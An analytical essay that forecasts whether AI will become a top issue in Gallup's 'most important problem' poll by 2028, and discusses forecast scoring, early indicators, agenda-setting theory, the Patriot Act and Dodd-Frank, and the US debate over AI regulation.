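The mean is well above the most likely outcome, which is around 2%. AI's share can fall by at most one point, because it can't go below zero, but it could rise by 24 or more. The shock accounts for nearly half of the mean, even though it has only a one-in-ten chance of happening. Someone who believed these inputs should be a little surprised by a result of 5% and not at all surprised by 2%.

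Metaculus's 11.7% is a median, so it should be compared with this forecast's median of roughly 2%, not its mean of 5.3%. The two forecasts are much further apart than a comparison with the mean would suggest.

### What the answer depends on

The shock probability is the input people are most likely to disagree about. The next table varies it while holding the probability of a gradual rise at 25%, so any increase lowers the probability of the no-trigger scenario.

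| Chance of a shock | Mean share | Chance of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 6% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 10% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 14% |
| 20% | 7.6% | 22% |
| 56% | 15.9% | 50% |

Every extra percentage point of shock probability adds about 0.8 points to the chance of reaching 10%. Metaculus's forecasters gave at least an even chance of reaching 10%, which would require the shock to be more likely than not. They may have had different scenarios in mind, such as a gradual rise to well above 6%. Still, somebody who agrees with 11.7% ought to be able to say which of these inputs is wrong.

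The input probabilities may also be too high. They imply a 6% chance that AI reaches 10% even without a shock, almost entirely through a gradual rise. But none of the four small Gallup categories that passed 10% got there gradually. Lowering the gradual rise's chance of reaching 10% from 20% to 5%, and the probability of a shock to 5%, would reduce the overall chance from 14% to 6%. Both estimates seem defensible.

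### How much of a change is noise?

Gallup interviews a sample of Americans, so its figures would move around even if nobody changed their mind. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 1,000, this comes to about 0.6 points either way. Real polls are less precise because pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the population. Gallup states a margin of four points for its July sample of 1,200, whereas the formula gives 2.8 for an answer near 50%. This implies that Gallup's 1,200 interviews are only as precise as a simple random sample of about 600, which gives a margin of about 0.8 points for an answer near 1%.

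A move from 1% to 2% may be noise, so it is very weak evidence that concern about AI has doubled. Both readings have errors, and the margin on the difference between them is about 1.4 points. Rounding adds to the problem, since a "1%" followed by a "2%" could be 1.4% followed by 1.6%. If the true share stayed at exactly 1% all year, a monthly poll this precise would still show 2% or more about one month in seven, and very probably at least once in the year.

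Gallup published no such figure between October 2025 and September 2026, which suggests the true share was a bit below 1%. In July, about three of the 1,200 respondents gave a technology answer.

Sampling error adds very little to the uncertainty about January 2028. If the true share were 10%, the margin of error would be two to three points, which is small compared with the difference between 2% and 25%.

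### Why a straight line fails

The simplest forecast extends a line fitted to past readings. For AI, a year of readings at or below 1% gives a nearly flat line and a forecast of about 1%. That could well be right, but the line gives no information about the chance of a jump, because the data don't include one.

Extrapolating from a sudden jump is worse. Immigration rose from 10% to 20% of answers to Gallup between January and February 2026. If it had kept rising by 10 points a month, it would have reached 70% by July, but the actual figure was 12%.

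More sophisticated forecasters also make the mistake of assuming that growth will continue. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave AI models 50 simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially for 60 time steps, and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. In every epidemic, a public-health measure later caused a sudden drop in cases. The more capable models did worse because they spotted the exponential growth and raised their high-end estimates to follow it. When the researchers made the growth linear but kept the drop, the more capable models did better.

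Noting that a trend could break didn't reliably improve forecasts. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s. Its written reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but returned to the trend, and its middle estimates were roughly seven million times too high.

Like an epidemic, public attention has periods of rapid growth that end suddenly. If AI jumps to 8% in some month of 2027 and the harm isn't continuing, the record of guns and immigration suggests that 5% would be a better guess for the next month than the 20% that many people will be tempted to forecast.

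A better statistical starting point is the full range of past changes, including the rare large ones. *Stability and change in the public's policy agenda* (Yildirim, 2022) uses nearly a million Americans' answers to the "most important problem" question, from 1939 to 2015, to study how priorities change from year to year. A forecaster could take the small issues in data like these and check what happened to each a year later. This would give a range of possible results for AI, most of them close to zero.

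### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the standard way to score a forecast of something that either happens or doesn't. The score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The table shows the scores for three forecasts of whether technology will reach 10%. The last column shows each forecast's expected score if the true chance is 14%.

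| Forecast | Score if it falls short of 10% | Score if it reaches 10% | Expected score if the true chance is 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.001 | 0.941 | 0.133 |
| 14% | 0.020 | 0.740 | 0.120 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, whatever it is, so those who care about the score have no reason to exaggerate or play safe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

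Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters scored 0.096 and the public about 0.121 on questions from ForecastBench, a running test of human and AI forecasters. Someone with no skill who said "3%" for all 116 small issues in the base-rate count would have scored better, at 0.033, because hardly any of those issues took off. Saying "0%" for all of them would have scored 0.034. To show skill, a forecaster of AI's rank as an issue therefore has to beat the base rate on the same questions, and the differences in Brier score will be small when events are rare. A logarithmic score separates such forecasters better because it gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who said 0% about something that then happened.

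Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a more readable version of the Brier score, in which always forecasting 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. Forecasters rank the same under both versions.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A Brier score for the 10% threshold treats 9% and 1% as the same result. To score the whole forecast, one can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

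CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*

*F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the result will be *z* or lower, and *y* is the actual result. The term **1**[*z* ≥ *y*] is 1 when *z* is at or above *y* and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in effect the sum of the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so lower is better. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute difference between the forecast and the result.

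Here are the scores, in percentage points, for the three-scenario forecast and for two people who each name a single figure. To keep the arithmetic short, the calculation assigns each scenario's full probability to its typical share.

| Forecast | Result is 1% | Result is 12% | Result is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 0 | 11 | 24 |
| Exactly 11.7% | 10.7 | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| 2% (0.65), 6% (0.25) or 25% (0.10) | 1.7 | 6.7 | 17.1 |

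The scenario forecast never has the best score in this table. It gives up a little accuracy in the likely case to limit the damage in the unlikely ones, and its advantage would only show up over many questions. (Metaculus collects a range from each forecaster, so its real score would probably be better than the middle row's if the result were 1% or 25%, and worse if it were 12%.)

CRPS also shows where a forecast went wrong. The small Metaculus group that forecast the 2025 figure gave quartiles of 0.81%, 1.44% and 3.27%, and the result was 0.625%. When the result is below a quartile, the penalty for that quartile is the distance between them times the probability the forecaster had put above it. The penalties are about 0.14, 0.41 and 0.66, so more than half of the total came from the top quartile. The forecasters were only slightly wrong about the lower end, but they gave far too much probability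 to a high share.

The choice of score can change which forecaster looks better. Merrill and colleagues had AI models forecast events in a strategy game. The more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions, scored with Brier, but worse on questions about exact numbers over long periods, scored with CRPS. The same reversal appeared when the researchers calculated Brier scores from the models' numerical forecasts, so the question format didn't cause it. They recommend reporting both kinds of score, which also seems right for forecasts of AI's rank among political issues.

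### Why one election can't show calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 14% chance happen about 14% of the time. One result can't show this, whichever way it goes. The 3% and 14% forecasts both imply that technology will probably fall short of 10% in January 2028, and that result would be only 1.13 times as likely under the 3% forecast as under the 14% one. Reaching 10% would be more informative, because it would be nearly five times as likely under the 14% forecast as under the 3% one.

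With thirty independent questions, it is fairly easy to tell a forecaster who says 14% from one who says 3%. The probability that none of the events happens is about 1% if each has a 14% chance, and 40% if each has a 3% chance. Telling 14% from 10% would take around 300 questions.

American presidential elections are too rare to provide enough forecasts to score, but related questions can help. If Gallup repeats its 107-country survey, a forecaster could predict technology's share of answers in each country. Forecasters can also predict whether a share will pass several thresholds, such as 2%, 5% and 10%, by several dates.

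These questions are correlated, though. An AI accident that frightened the world would raise the share in dozens of countries at once, and a single reading of 12% settles the questions about three thresholds. If 100 questions have an average correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

It is therefore better to test forecasters on other issues too. A forecaster could publish a probability each year for every category on Gallup's list, such as healthcare, guns and drugs. That would test the relevant skill of judging how often small issues become major ones. It wouldn't test whether the forecaster understands AI, so a good record on guns and healthcare would justify only partial trust in their AI forecasts.

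### Who should make the forecast?

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the comparison relied on extrapolation because the human forecasts dated from 2024. In Metaculus's summer tournament, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin far too small to be significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

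The scenario method depends on conditional questions, such as "if there is a wave of AI layoffs, what share will name technology?", and AI forecasters seem to be weaker at these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, and that experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters. Human and AI forecasters are also both weak at predicting AI progress. Good Judgment notes that most ForecastBench questions with known answers are short-range. A good score on questions about next month is only mild evidence of skill at forecasting January 2028.

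Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy, provided the forecasters are good and don't all think alike. An earlier experiment described in *Foresight Arena* found that twelve language models together were about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that three different models became more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts, but copies of the same model did not. Giving the models more background information made no difference. Adding more forecasters doesn't always help. In Metaculus's tournament, a team of all 274 bots did much worse against the professionals than the team of ten.

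The method of combining forecasts also matters. If three people put the chance of reaching 10% at 3%, 14% and 50%, the average is 22% and the median is 14%. The average gives a lot of influence to the one person who expects a shock, which helps if that person has relevant knowledge and hurts otherwise, so it helps to ask for reasons before averaging.

### Can news and searches predict attention?

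Monthly polls are slow, so researchers have looked for faster signs. *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (2018) found that public attention responded to news only when there was a lot of it and the stories resembled one another. It also found that features of the news helped predict federal legislation independently of changes in public opinion. The "causal" in the title refers to Granger causality, which means that earlier values of one series help predict another. This doesn't prove that the news caused the laws, since an event such as an oil spill can lead to both.

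News about AI in 2026 was plentiful but varied, with stories about layoffs, data centers, hacking and mathematics. If similarity matters as much as that research suggests, coverage of one story, told the same way by every outlet, would raise AI's rank more than the same amount of coverage spread across unconnected stories.

The delay between news coverage and its effect on public priorities is uncertain. In a dissertation on environmental news, Salwen found that coverage had its greatest effect on readers' priorities over eight to ten weeks. The Parkland shooting changed Gallup's figures in under a month, so a shock evidently works faster.

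Web searches respond even faster. Research cited in *What We Read, What We Search* (2018) found that news coverage drove searches about Ebola in the United States, and that searches for a rumour about Barack Obama tracked the news most closely on the day of publication.

But searches are a poor measure of which issues people think are most important. *Internet search data and issue salience* (Mellon, 2014) compared Google searches with answers to Gallup's surveys and found that searches worked as a measure for four issues: fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism. *Googling environmental issues* had some success with the environment after selecting 39 specialised queries. *Comparing the 'Most Important Problem' Measure of Issue Salience and Google Trends* (Weiss and Binder, 2026) found hardly any match between searches and survey answers in Germany. In two surveys in late 2023,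 about half of respondents named immigration as the top problem, but the most searched of the corresponding topics were war, the coronavirus and tax.

Search data is probably even harder to interpret for AI, because people search for "AI" when they want to use it. A rise in searches for chatbots could come from students who want help with essays. Searches for "AI layoffs" or "data center electricity bill" would be more useful, but forecasters would need to check them against polls first.

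Legislative data have a similar problem. *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* (2023) trained models to predict which policy proposals journalists would cover. Such predictions could give early warning of attention to an AI bill, but they depend on journalists continuing to cover the same kinds of proposal as before, which is least likely when a new issue is taking off.

### Early indicators, in order

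After a trigger event, the signs would probably move in roughly the order below. This order is an informed guess, and politicians in particular may act before any such event.

| Indicator | When it would be expected to move | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measures of harm, such as announced AI job cuts and electricity prices | At once, or months ahead in a gradual rise | Harm may have little to do with AI |
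| Amount and similarity of news coverage | Within days | Voters may ignore it |
| Searches for specific AI harms | The same day or soon after | People search for what they want to know, not what they rank highest |
| Politicians' posts, press releases and advertisements | Days to weeks | Politicians can misjudge voters |
| Polls that list AI as an option | Weeks | The list reminds people of AI |
| Gallup's open-ended question | Under a month after a shock, two or three months in slower cases | Small changes are noise |
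| Bills and hearings | Weeks to months | Many bills go nowhere |
| Laws and budgets | Months to years | They may pass for other reasons |

Laws come last because passing a law involves more obstacles than answering a survey. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* compared changes in the public's priorities with changes in several kinds of government output and found that the obstacles each institution adds explained most of the differences in how those outputs changed.

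An indicator is useful only if the forecaster decides in advance what it would mean. For example, AI scored 3% or 4% in 2026 on Echelon's question about the two biggest issues. A forecaster might judge that a score of 10% in the summer of 2027 would have a 60% chance in the gradual-rise scenario and a 10% chance in the no-trigger scenario. That score would then raise the probability of a gradual rise from 25% to about 63% and lower the probability of no trigger from 65% to about 27%. The probability of a shock would stay at 10%, because a summer poll can't detect an accident that hasn't happened. The chance of AI reaching 10% on Gallup's question in January 2028 would rise from 14% to 21%.

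That is a modest change, given how striking the news about AI would be. More than a third of the new figure would still come from the shock, which could happen after months when no indicator moved.

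## What does public attention do to policy?

Public attention makes governments more likely to act on a problem and makes it harder for companies to get their way unnoticed. It does much less to ensure that the resulting law is good. If AI became a top issue, politicians in a hurry would mostly choose from existing proposals.

### Why prepared proposals win

The political scientist John Kingdon wrote *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) to explain why Congress suddenly takes up ideas it has ignored for years. Based on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy, he described three processes that run mostly separately. Officials come to see a condition as a problem government should fix. Specialists work on proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. Elections and shifts in the national mood make politicians more or less willing to act. A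 policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and it can close within months if attention moves on.

A complicated bill can easily take longer to write than a policy window stays open, so people who already have a bill written start with a big advantage. Kingdon called those who push a favourite proposal through the window "policy entrepreneurs".

The European Union already had a draft data protection law when a scandal created the chance to pass it. On 2 June 2013, according to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), the politician steering the draft through the European Parliament complained that it had drawn more than 3,000 amendments, mostly from Silicon Valley companies. Four days later, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, which implicated the same companies. The Parliament passed the law the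 following March, with only ten members opposed.

The leaks were also a huge story in the United States, but the Obama administration had no privacy bill ready. By the time officials had drafted one, the commerce secretary wanted tech companies consulted. The weakened bill pleased neither side and died, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper says in an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* The comparison is imperfect because the American government had done the spying and had less to gain from dwelling on it.

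Proposals can also wait a long time for a chance to pass. Culpepper told Gultasli in *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’* that about 200 American food-hygiene bills failed between 1880 and 1900. Congress finally acted in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described conditions in the meatpacking plants.

Kingdon's theory is more useful for planning than for prediction, since it is easy to identify a policy window after a law has passed. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the Senate voted on a bipartisan bill to expand background checks on gun buyers. About nine in ten Americans supported expanded checks, but the bill got 54 votes and needed 60. Using the theory to attribute the defeat to a lack of political will only restates that the bill failed.

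### Quiet politics

Culpepper (2011) argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that companies do best on issues few voters follow. The book compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set rules on corporate takeovers, an issue that rarely decides elections. Legislators would win few votes by mastering takeover law, so most deferred to people who already understood it, many of whom worked for the companies. Culpepper thinks managers' influence comes much more from this deference and their companies' lobbying capacity than from campaign donations.

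Managers had a harder time on executive pay, which does make voters angry. Morgan and Ibsen's *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes Culpepper's summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

Mark Smith studied more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. He also found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, American Affairs reports, partly because the issues that unite American business are often ones that voters notice. The study is less informative about narrow technical rules that matter to a handful of firms, where quiet politics should work best.

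Experiments support one part of the argument, that bad publicity increases demand for regulation. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee used survey experiments in six countries to test the effect of news coverage of bank scandals. Taeku Lee told Grossmann that across this and related studies, people who read real news stories about a corporate scandal consistently became more supportive of regulation. Stories that featured the victims had about the same effect as plain accounts of what the company did, though Lee had expected them to work better.

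These experiments measured opinions, and a legislature still has to act on a change in opinion before the law changes. Lee also accepted that the average effect on reform might be small if researchers pooled every corporate scandal. The scandals that led to reform are famous partly because they are unusual. Prospect adds that the most convincing of them are at least ten years old, and that voters now share fewer sources of news.

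Party loyalty can cancel a scandal's effect on support for regulation. In Britain, France and Germany, people who read that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming wanted more climate regulation, but in the United States only Democrats did. After the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent Democratic donor, 31% of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14% of Republicans. The parties' voters are still fairly close on AI, so a scandal at an AI company could plausibly increase support for regulation among both, though this may change if AI becomes a Democratic issue by 2028.

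Public attention doesn't always hurt business. When Swiss voters were considering an inheritance tax, companies helped defeat it by presenting it as a threat to small family firms, according to *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021). Like companies, Denmark's strongest trade unions make deals away from public attention.

### Do governments follow opinion more on salient issues?

Public attention generally makes policy more responsive to public opinion, though the effect is far from automatic. In a 1983 article, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and the match was closest for large, lasting changes on salient issues. Paul Burstein also concluded in a 2003 review that salience strengthens the effect of opinion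 on policy.

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) made a more demanding comparison. They estimated support for 39 policies in each American state and checked whether the state had adopted them. Salience was among the strongest influences on how well policy matched opinion. Even so, states did what the majority wanted only about half the time.

These results are hard to apply to obscure issues, because pollsters mostly ask about issues that people have heard of. Cause and effect can also run both ways. Politicians who have already decided to act may give speeches that draw attention to an issue and win people over, so the law that follows looks like a response to the public.

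Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a well-known 2014 article. Using 1,779 survey questions, they found that average citizens' views had almost no independent effect on policy after accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups. Critics point out that average and affluent Americans agree on most questions, which makes it hard to separate their influence.

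The effect of public attention also depends on the institution. Within a month of the Parkland shooting, Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21, while Congress made only small changes. If AI followed the same pattern, a surge of attention would change state law before federal law.

Polls also show legislators the general direction the public favors, but very little detail. If AI became a more salient issue, the 86% of Americans who back independent safety standards would be more likely to get some. Most of them have not formed a view on who should do the testing or which models should be tested.

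### The Patriot Act and Dodd-Frank

A crisis can affect the speed and quality of legislation. Two American examples are the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's powers to investigate terrorism, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation.

| | Patriot Act | Dodd-Frank Act |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Financial crash of September 2008 |
| Became law | 26 October 2001, after 45 days | 21 July 2010, after 22 months |
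| Prepared before the crisis | Money-laundering rules; several surveillance powers | Mortgage-lending rules; shareholder votes on executive pay; the idea of a consumer agency |
| Scrutiny | Two public hearings on the proposals | More than a year of hearings and votes |
| Room for correction | More than a dozen provisions would expire unless renewed | Regulators wrote the details over several years |

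Congress could move so fast in 2001 because it already had plenty of draft legislation. On 3 August, Senator Carl Levin and five colleagues from both parties introduced a money-laundering bill after a long Senate investigation of correspondent banking (Congressional Record, 2001). According to the Congressional Research Service, several Congresses had looked at the subject, but no legislation had enough support until the September 11 attacks. Twelve weeks after Levin introduced the bill, money-laundering rules became law as a whole section of the Patriot Act.

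Many of the surveillance measures in the USA PATRIOT Act also came from existing law or earlier proposals in Congress, according to *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005). The Senate passed a forerunner of the Act on 13 September 2001, after about half an hour of debate on a text that senators had received 30 minutes earlier. Senator Jon Kyl said that some of its provisions came from a bill the Senate had passed a year and a half before. The forerunner also let investigators use a single court order, valid nationwide, to record the addressing information of emails as well as the numbers people dialled.

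The final act got little more scrutiny. The Senate limited debate to four hours, and the two chambers skipped the usual conference to settle their differences. Members of both parties worried about civil liberties, so Congress set over a dozen provisions to expire at the end of 2005, according to *Memo to Interested Persons Outlining What Congress Should Do* (Edgar, 2005).

One of the Patriot Act's new powers later became the legal basis for collecting millions of Americans' telephone records in bulk. James Sensenbrenner, the act's main author in the House, said the act had never authorised this, according to *USA Patriot Act*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the programme. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Snowden revealed it.

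Haste explains only part of this. EPIC notes that in 2010, after months of debate, Congress renewed three of the expiring provisions unchanged for a year. Legislators had time to fix the law, but voters had lost much of their interest in it while the security agencies remained interested.

Dodd-Frank had a longer window, but it nearly closed. In April 2010 Senate Republicans were blocking the bill to win concessions. On 27 April Senator Carl Levin, who chaired an investigations subcommittee, questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about emails in which employees had called an investment they were selling to clients a "shitty deal". Within days the Republicans let the bill go to debate. *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, by Culpepper and Lee, argues that nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill, but opposing it in public had become too embarrassing. It finds that the hearings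 gave journalists a clear story, with Goldman and its chief executive as the face of finance. Regulators had added to the pressure by suing Goldman for fraud eleven days before the hearing.

Parts of Dodd-Frank were older than the crash. In 2007 the House passed a bill against predatory mortgage lending and another to give shareholders an advisory vote on executive pay, and versions of both ended up in the act. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a consumer agency for financial products in a magazine article that year. Other parts came later. President Obama proposed the "Volcker rule", which restricts banks from trading for their own profit, in January 2010.

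The extra time produced a more considered law, but quiet politics could still affect it. Congress left nearly 400 rules for regulators to write, and few voters follow that work. Regulators didn't finish the Volcker rule until December 2013. In 2018 Congress loosened the requirements for mid-sized banks. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023, although poor management also contributed heavily.

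The two laws suggest that a proposal's readiness is little guide to its merits, though they are too few to show that slow legislation is better in general. The money-laundering rules and the surveillance powers passed in the same policy window, and both were ready because someone had wanted them for years. In an AI crisis, the proposal that is already written could equally come from safety researchers, an AI company or a security agency.

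### The dispute over AI

In his April 2026 essay *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht argues that people who want AI regulation are usually mistaken to make the issue as salient as possible, as some have concluded they should. He thinks attention ties AI policy to whatever else voters are upset about. Once people are talking about AI and jobs, he argues, they will blame AI for unemployment from any source. Support for a bill will then rise and fall with the economy, whatever the bill's merits.

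Leicht divides AI policy into two kinds. The first kind needs precision, because a slightly wrong version could be worse than nothing. Safety rules for the most advanced models may be one example, since heavy-handed rules could lead companies to keep their best systems for internal use, where outsiders can't see them. International treaties may be another. Leicht wants experts and politicians to settle these matters early, through compromise and with little publicity.

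Other issues, most clearly job losses, will attract public attention whatever anyone does. For these issues, Leicht advises people to work out in advance what a populist politician could usefully propose. Someone who wants to help displaced workers might persuade such politicians that a higher corporate income tax is as popular as a tax on AI usage and is better policy. A company might prepare to support generous but temporary welfare payments.

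Leicht had earlier argued against building a mass movement for AI safety, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). Movements need simple demands that stay the same for years, Leicht wrote, but the right demands on AI keep changing. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would already have been useless. Politicians might also discount genuine public concern if they thought wealthy funders had manufactured it.

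The main objection is that AI companies will spend whatever it takes to block regulation, so only public pressure can get it passed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the case for mobilising people looks stronger now that the industry has its own super PACs. It also describes the results of quieter work as fragile. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included transparency requirements that safety advocates had wanted, but Donald Trump rescinded it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that by working behind the scenes, safety advocates left a vacuum for lobbyists and populists to fill.

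Leicht accepts that trying to make AI a bigger public issue is rational if companies refuse to compromise. But Leicht argues that supporters of AI regulation have money, good policy ideas and allies in Washington, unlike poor campaigners fighting a rich industry such as tobacco. They can also warn companies that voters will demand harsher rules later, and on this view that prospect can produce a deal before the public becomes angry.

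The other objection is that Leicht's approach is undemocratic, because it would delay the public's say on some of the biggest decisions about AI. Leicht admits to being troubled by this, but argues that elected representatives are entitled to try solutions first, and that voters can then judge the results. Leicht would give representatives at least until the next presidential election.

Leicht also concedes that some policies will never pass quietly, such as "widespread redistribution in response to labor impacts". The obvious losers from a tax on AI profits big enough to support millions of people would have good lobbyists, so the tax's supporters would need voters behind them.

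Another critic thinks the choice Leicht offers doesn't exist. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to a different essay by Leicht, argues that an anti-AI movement is already forming and that people worried about extinction should join it and steer it. Leicht answered that the movement will happen, but that safety advocates will probably have enough influence to damage their own cause and too little to control the details. For example, most of the movement might be satisfied by a national pause that left other countries free to continue, which Leicht thinks would make the world less safe. The critic doubts that advocates would have exactly that much influence. A commenter on the reply pointed out that Bernie Sanders's data-center bill already includes limits on exporting AI chips.

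### Which claims hold up?

Leicht's advice to prepare proposals early has the best evidence behind it, and most critics could accept it. Text written in advance shaped both the Patriot Act and Dodd-Frank, and the Snowden leaks helped privacy campaigners most where a bill already existed. Advocates who draw public attention to an issue without having a bill ready may end up helping someone else's bill.

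There is also good evidence that public attention is more effective at blocking policies than at shaping new ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after opposition from groups as different as Nashville musicians and people who fear human extinction. These groups could all oppose the ban without agreeing on what laws the states should pass.

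Public attention can make policy less precise, but for the Patriot Act and Dodd-Frank, drafting time seems to have mattered more than the amount of attention. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and the law was imprecise. Dodd-Frank was more precise because committees had spent over a year on the text by the time public anger got it past Senate Republicans. Congress might also act within weeks of a sudden AI accident, whereas a slow rise in job losses would leave more time to write a careful law.

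Leicht's hope for quiet compromise has less support. According to research on quiet politics, low attention favours whoever has the most expertise and the best access to legislators, and on AI that is usually the companies. Safety groups had matched the industry's election spending by mid-2026, but if Culpepper is right, donations aren't the main source of business influence. Leicht's better argument is that safety groups have their own expertise, which puts them in a stronger position than campaigners were in on takeover law.

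Some AI regulation can pass with little public attention, so it is too strong to claim that industry will block everything unless the public is aroused. California and New York both passed safety laws for advanced AI in 2025, when fewer than one American in a hundred named technology as the top problem. The laws are modest, roughly what one would expect from quiet politics with well-informed people on both sides. Imposing larger costs on the industry would probably take more public pressure, and Leicht's concession about redistribution could apply to strict safety rules too.

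Evidence can't settle whether voters are entitled to decide sooner. Leicht's answer is reasonable for laws that a later Congress could easily repeal, but less reasonable for a treaty or for systems that companies couldn't withdraw once the economy depended on them. It also depends on officials taking account of what people want while working quietly. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) describes AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia in which fewer than 1% of citizens took part and officials rarely showed whether the comments had affected their decisions.

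The hardest part of Leicht's plan to defend is the suggestion that both sides spend their political money persuading politicians to leave delicate AI issues alone. Legislators often negotiate compromises with little publicity, but voters can still object when they see the result. Paying to keep a subject out of an election takes away one of the few chances voters have to object.

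## What follows for policy agendas by 2028?

States and foreign governments will probably make more binding rules for AI before November 2028 than Congress will, wherever AI ranks among voters' concerns. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but Donald Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. More public attention would mainly make it harder for Trump and Senate Republicans to reject those bills.

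### What is already on the agenda

Washington's longest-running fight over AI is about preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025, Trump issued an executive order that December. In it, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as protection from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order didn't repeal any state laws, because a president can't strike them down alone. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase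 State AI* (2026).

Members of Congress have twice tried to trade preemption of state AI laws for safety rules. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise and sweeping regulation.

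In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws and legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm (a "duty of care"), as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Without an agreed text, the alarm that month achieved little. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window to act before the midterms was already "essentially shut". Two weeks later, talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election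 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 die, and Cruz will then lose the committee chair.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) identified Trump's opposition to regulation as another obstacle. He has preferred voluntary measures. An order in June invited companies to submit new models for review and ruled out compulsory licensing, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished the testing framework in August but kept it from the public. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and mentions possible future "laws or regulations",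 according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Trump could sign a law without contradicting the accord, but its wording is weak evidence that he would.

The main binding American rules for the most advanced models come from two states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Neither law requires companies to get permission before releasing a model.

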